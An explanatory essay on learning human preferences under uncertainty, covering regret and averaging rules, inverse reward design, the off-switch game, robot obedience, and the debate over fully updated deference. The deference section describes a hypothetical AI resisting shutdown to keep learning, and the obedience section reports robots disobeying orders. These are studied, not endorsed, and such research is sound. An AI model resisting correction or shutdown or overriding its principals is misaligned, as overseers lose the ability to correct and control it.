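When preferences and mistakes are estimated together, several combinations usually fit, and a system helping someone may have to act before anyone can narrow them down. Suppose a system is booking a holiday for a person, and two reward functions fit everything the person has said and done: R1, in which the person loves the mountains and hates the sea, and R2, in which the reverse is true. The system can book the mountains, the sea, or a weekend in a city that the person would mildly enjoy in either case.

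| Action | Value under R1 | Value under R2 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 10 | −10 | 0 | 20 |
| Sea | −10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| City | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The averages treat R1 and R2 as equally likely. Choosing the city gives a regret of 6 under both, because the best holiday would have been worth 10.

A system that acts on the most likely preference books the mountains whenever R1 is more probable than R2. If the probability of R1 is 60%, the mountains have an average value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, compared with 4 for the city. A system that maximises average value chooses the city until the probability of R1 passes 70%. One that minimises the largest possible regret chooses the city whatever the probabilities, so even if it were 99% sure of R1, it would give up 6 points to guard against a 1% chance of R2.

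The system can also ask again. A fully reliable answer would raise the expected value from 4 to 10, so asking is worthwhile if it costs less than 6. An answer that is right 80% of the time is worth only 2, because following it gives 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. At 70% or below, the answer is worth nothing, because the system should book the city whatever the person says. (These figures assume that the system has no incentive to steer the answer.)

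Averages and regrets both depend on putting the two reward functions on a common scale. If every value under R2 were ten times as large, someone who always picks the best option would make the same choices. But the sea's average would rise to 45 and the city's only to 22, so the system would book the sea. The regret rule would switch to the sea as well. The person has only one of the two reward functions, so their choices can't show how to weigh a point under one against a point under the other.

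### Adding the opposites

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the opposite of each candidate fits the same behaviour if the person always chooses badly. Suppose the system adds −R1 and −R2 to the list and treats all four as equally likely. The last row of the table shows a coin toss between the mountains and the sea.

| Action | R1 | R2 | −R1 | −R2 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
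| Mountains | 10 | −10 | −10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Sea | −10 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 20 |
| City | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 14 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The average is now zero for every possible action, because each value cancels against its opposite. The regret rule still distinguishes between the actions, but it now recommends the coin toss. As in the earlier two-button example, hedging limits the expected loss to half the largest possible regret, but it ignores everything the system has learned about the person.

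Asking doesn't help either. Someone with R1 who answers sensibly says "mountains", and so does someone with −R1 who always answers against their own interests. Both R1 and −R1 still fit after that answer, so every average is still zero.

The observer therefore has to narrow the set, or at least weight it, before any of these rules is useful. Giving the opposites less weight is enough. If R1 and R2 together have a probability of 90%, the city's average is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.2, while the averages for the mountains and the sea stay at zero. The observer only has to assume that people are more likely to pursue what they want than its opposite, but no decision rule can supply that assumption.

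### Treating a written goal as evidence

A reward function written by hand is also an answer that a system can interpret too literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to cross dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function that scores dirt above grass. The robot then encounters lava, which she never considered, and may drive into it if it follows her reward function literally.

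Their method treats the written reward function as evidence of the one she had in mind. It assumes that she tested her choice in a particular training environment and that it worked reasonably well there:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

Here β measures how good she is at writing reward functions. The training environment contained no lava, so a reward function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The robot learns that she prefers dirt to grass, but it remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

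Maximising the average would waste this knowledge, because it produces the same plan as a single reward function with average values. If the lava's possible values average out to something harmless, the robot drives into it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the route with the best worst case. In simulations on maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It avoided lava reliably when its sensors could identify each type of ground. All the methods did much worse when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, since it sometimes mistook lava for the target.

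Planning for the worst case requires a reference point. In the holiday example, the worst outcome is −10 for both the mountains and the sea, and 4 for the city. Adding 20 to every value under R2 wouldn't change any choice the person makes, but it would raise the worst outcome for the mountains to 10, so a worst-case planner would choose the mountains. Using regret avoids this problem because it compares each action with the best one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. If the reference point is the starting position, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If it is typical behaviour from training, the robot falls back on similar behaviour. Typical behaviour worked best in their preliminary tests, probably because the new maps resembled the old ones.

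A robot this cautious also avoids good things that its designer didn't mention, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers expected follow-up questions to be the main remedy. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the designer as choosing a reward function from a set of options, so a written goal is much like any other answer to a question. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists worst-case planning and comparison with a baseline as alternative ways to be cautious.

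All of this depends on at least one candidate being close to the true reward. The method also assumes that designers' errors aren't systematic, so it wouldn't correct an engineer who always overvalues speed. It recovers what the engineer intended, which may differ from what the robot's owner wants.

### Letting people overrule the system

A cautious system can also defer to a person. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and give a person the chance to switch it off. Suppose the holiday system can either book the mountains, which are equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, or book nothing, which is worth 0. If it books without asking, the average value is 0. If it announces the plan and the person vetoes it whenever it is bad, the value is equally likely to be 10 or 0, which averages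 5. The system therefore gains by leaving the off switch working.

The gain from announcing the plan shrinks as the system becomes more confident. If it is 90% sure that the person loves the mountains, booking at once is worth 8 and announcing the plan is worth 9. If the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, announcing is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 8, and the gain disappears. With equal stakes on both sides, the system defers only if it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than the system is. Refusing to defer is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

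Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extend this to a robot that learns from a series of orders. They prove that a robot that maximises the average over the reward functions still possible does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, provided its model of the person is correct. It does better whenever the person isn't perfectly rational, but only by disobeying some orders.

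The advantage over blind obedience can disappear if the system's model of human preferences is wrong. Suppose a coffee robot assumes that the value of a coffee rises or falls in proportion to its size. Under that assumption, a medium coffee is never the best choice, so the robot never brings one, even if someone orders it. In simulations, robots whose models left out features people cared about disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than robots that obeyed blindly. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that obeyed blindly.

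Under the rule that did worst in the holiday example, a robot acts on the single reward function that makes the person's orders most probable, ignoring its prior beliefs. Misjudging how often the person slips doesn't change this robot's actions, because the error multiplies all the estimated rewards by the same number. The same error can change the actions of a robot that maximises the average. The robot that ignores its prior beliefs also obeys the first order if any robot that acts on an estimate of the reward would. It can therefore test itself by obeying ten orders and checking how often its estimate from each order alone would have led to the same action. If the actions often differ, it is probably missing something and should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their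 models are better.

### Does the deference last?

A system that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that such deference therefore won't keep a powerful AI under control, an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, explains the objection with an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips are wrong. If it makes half red paperclips and half yellow staples, it expects half of the possible value, so letting people switch it off and take over may be better. But it expects to do better still by resisting,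 finding out which of the two people want, and then making only that. If people want neither, the AI can't discover this, because it only ever considered those three possibilities.

Russell replied that an AI can only become certain of something so wrong if its designers gave every other possibility a probability of zero. An AI that started with a broader range of possibilities would act cautiously and ask permission. He saw no problem if the AI only wanted to keep observing and this was guaranteed to be harmless. If it might do harm, the argument for leaving the off switch working would apply again. He added that an AI with a slightly wrong final estimate might still achieve 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than people would achieve without it.

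Yudkowsky answered that an AI will stop learning when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. It then acts on the average of the preferences that still fit. It can also foresee this and resist being switched off earlier. He expects that average to be far from what people value under any learning rule that anyone can currently write down. The post's author didn't take a side, but thought the disagreement depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people that it couldn't correct.

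The earlier results on underdetermination support part of Yudkowsky's case, because they imply that learning can end with doubts that no answer would remove. At that point, the off switch no longer provides evidence, because every remaining candidate preference already predicts when the person will press it. Uncertainty therefore gives a system a reason to accept correction only while it expects to learn from it. Designers who want to be able to stop the system after that need to give it some other reason. Whether the remaining errors would be disastrous depends on the designers' assumptions, and neither side measured how large the errors would be.

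### How far can people predict the system?

People who let a system act on an uncertain preference also need to know what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well people can predict an AI's choices in new situations from its past behaviour if they can't see its inner model of the world. They assume that the AI maximises a known measure of success (its reward) and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where people have observed it. The uncertainty is therefore about the AI's beliefs rather than its reward.

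One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure, which also affects the outcome, has two levels, and 40% of the patients in the data have the first level. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 works for half of them. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at the first level.

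The data don't guarantee that the AI will choose treatment 1, even though that choice seems obvious. The other 60% of patients have never had the first level, so the AI could believe anything about how they would respond at that level. It could expect treatment 1 to work for between 40% and 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for between 20% and 80%. Its estimate of treatment 1's advantage could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points. Without any data, the range would be −100 to +100, so the AI's behaviour narrows it, but not enough to rule out either choice.

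If 80% of the patients in the data had the first level, with the same success rates among them, the AI would have to expect treatment 1 to work for at least 80% of patients and treatment 0 for at most 60%. An observer could then be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. In general, the AI's choice is easier to predict when the new conditions were already common in the data. Bellot and colleagues prove that no choice can be ruled out if people tell the AI only that something about blood pressure will change, not how.

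The bounds remain informative when the assumptions are weakened somewhat. If the AI's beliefs about the original patients may be slightly wrong, the lower limit for treatment 1's advantage falls from −40 points to about −55 in one calculation. If the AI pursues its own idea of health, which counts at least 90% of successful treatments as successes, the limit is −64. If its idea of health might have nothing to do with the measured one, the limit returns to −100. Even under the strongest assumptions, the AI's behaviour reveals nothing about some of its beliefs. For example, it can never show whether the AI believes that a patient's outcome would have been the same if the patient had belonged to a different group, which is one definition of fairness.

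### Learning everything, or enough for the task

How much these gaps matter depends on what the system is for. Two reward functions can differ in nearly every way and still lead to the same delivery, so a parcel robot doesn't need to know which is right. A system only has to distinguish between candidate reward functions that lead to different actions within its task. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a babysitting robot that takes children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday, the park is on fire and their mother is blocking the door. The robot doesn't need to know what she thinks makes a good life to infer that she doesn't want them to go.

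The engineer's robot shows the weakness of this approach. Her reward function covered everything she expected the task to involve, but the task also turned out to involve lava. A system with limited knowledge of people's values therefore also needs to recognise when it has left the conditions it learned in, and then stop or ask. This becomes harder as the system gains power, because its actions affect more of what people care about.

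*What is ambitious value learning?* considers the alternative of learning everything a person cares about. Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data, enough to place people in simulated worlds with false memories and watch what they do. This lets him set aside practical problems, such as a system acting before it has finished learning. Russell argues that having a system learn values is more tractable than writing them down, just as writing a method for finding square roots is easier than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning people's values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, but said that nobody knows such a rule.

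A commenter on Shah's post proposed learning values in two stages. The system would first learn how a person wants to live while working out their values, perhaps in a safe place with time to think and talk to others. It would then learn their full values only from lives of that kind. Shah replied that this assumes people aren't mistaken about how they want their lives to go. For example, they might say they want freedom from manipulation but be better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about. The commenter agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about this, and said he wanted protection from manipulation only because he didn't know how to let an AI influence his values safely.

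If the evidence leaves a question open and nobody else settles it, the designers settle it through the probabilities and the decision rule they give the system. In the holiday example, the traveller is better placed than the designers to choose between the mountains and the sea, because the choice mainly affects the traveller and their answer is informative. But the traveller can't settle whether their answers mean the opposite of what they seem to, so the designers have to assume that they don't, and should state that assumption. When a choice affects other people, even a clear answer from one person isn't enough.

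A traveller who has never seen the mountains or the sea may not be able to say which they prefer. The system could then book a cheap day trip to each before committing to a longer holiday. The trips would give the traveller some basis for a preference, and a bad day trip would be a much smaller loss than a bad holiday. The system would still have to decide which trip to book first.
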